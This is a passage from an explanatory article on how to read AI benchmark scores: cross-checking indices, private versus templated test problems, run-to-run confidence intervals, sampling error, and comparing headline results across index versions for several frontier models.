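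Two scales that measure different things can provide a rough check on each other. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points went with about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 4.3 months, which is not far from the 3.6 months in the latest report. This agreement makes it less likely that either trend results from one organisation's methods. However, developers could have trained towards both sets of tests, which would make both trends too steep.

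### Private problems and margins of error

Artificial Analysis wanted to make it harder for developers to train towards its index, so it doubled the weight of private tests and hidden answers to 40% in version 4.2 and raised it to 60% in version 5.0. After the second change, the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model grew from 3 points to 12. ITHome concludes that practice on public problems had inflated the open models' scores. That may be true, but version 5.0 also gave more weight to long agent tasks, and open models may be worse at those. An evaluator would need public and private problems of the same kind to separate the two explanations.

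Private problems have drawbacks too. Outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and most of FrontierMath was private when 42% of its problems needed correcting. They also become less private with use, because testing a model normally means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

Roig instead publishes the type of problem and changes the details. His benchmark of office tasks has 19 templates, and the software fills in new values or files each time, so no model should see the same test twice. A developer can still train a model on the templates, but the model would at least have to learn to do the task.

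He also ran most models eight times and calculated a 95% confidence interval from the results:

mean ± *t* × *s* / √*R*

Here *s* is the standard deviation between runs, *R* is the number of runs, and *t* is 2.36 for eight runs. If a model averages 60% over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the interval is 60 ± 2.5.

That interval only covers variation between runs of the same tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and a model might do better or worse on another 66 of the same kind, however many times it repeats the first set. We can roughly estimate the resulting error for version 5.0.1 of the index. If each test is a random sample of tasks that a model has an even chance of passing, the index has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Two models take the same tasks, so some of this error cancels out when we compare them. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the gap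 between them also has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

A lead would then need to exceed about 3.4 points to be clear. GPT-6.2 Astra's two-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is too small to justify a ranking, and Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly below the threshold. Artificial Analysis was similarly cautious in July, when it called Opus 5 and Fable 5 "effectively tied" at 61 and 60.

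### From headlines to a statement that holds

If one headline reports a score of 62 on the Artificial Analysis index for Muse Spark 1.3 and another reports 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Spark seems to be ahead by four points.

But Muse Spark's 62 comes from the August version, and Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, when version 4.3 was already in use. On version 4.3 Muse Spark scores 48, ten points behind Opus 5.5. Without that figure, the reader could have subtracted the average fall of 12 points from 62 and got 50, which is still eight points behind. This conversion was wrong by four points for Astra, but an error of that size wouldn't close the gap.

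Opus 5.5 scored about ten points higher than Muse Spark 1.3 on version 4.3 of the index, with both at their highest effort settings and Opus 5.5 using a fallback, a substitute model that takes over some requests. Artificial Analysis made two small revisions to version 4.3 during September, changing some judges and the way it fits certain ratings, but these are unlikely to account for the gap. The difference doesn't establish that Opus 5.5 is the better choice at a lower price, or that it is better at AI research, which makes up little of the index.

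The same checks give a less clear result for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI reports that Astra beat Fable by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model took over. If Fable scored 50% on its 113 tasks, its score on all 122 could be between 46.3% and 53.7%, and Astra's lead between 1.8 and 9.2 points.

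The cost comparison is uneven too. Fable ran at its maximum setting, while Astra ran at "xhigh", one step below its maximum. Opus 5.5 costs ten times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest, so a slightly lower setting might have made Fable much cheaper without lowering its score much.

Astra is probably ahead on Agents' Last Exam, and Fable may be slightly ahead on the index, but neither result is strong evidence of which is the better AI researcher. Both fell short in Epoch AI's test on its own work, so that test doesn't rank them either. On this evidence, a developer has no good reason to prefer either model for research. It would learn more by running each model several times, with the same budget, on the same few projects from the developer's own backlog.
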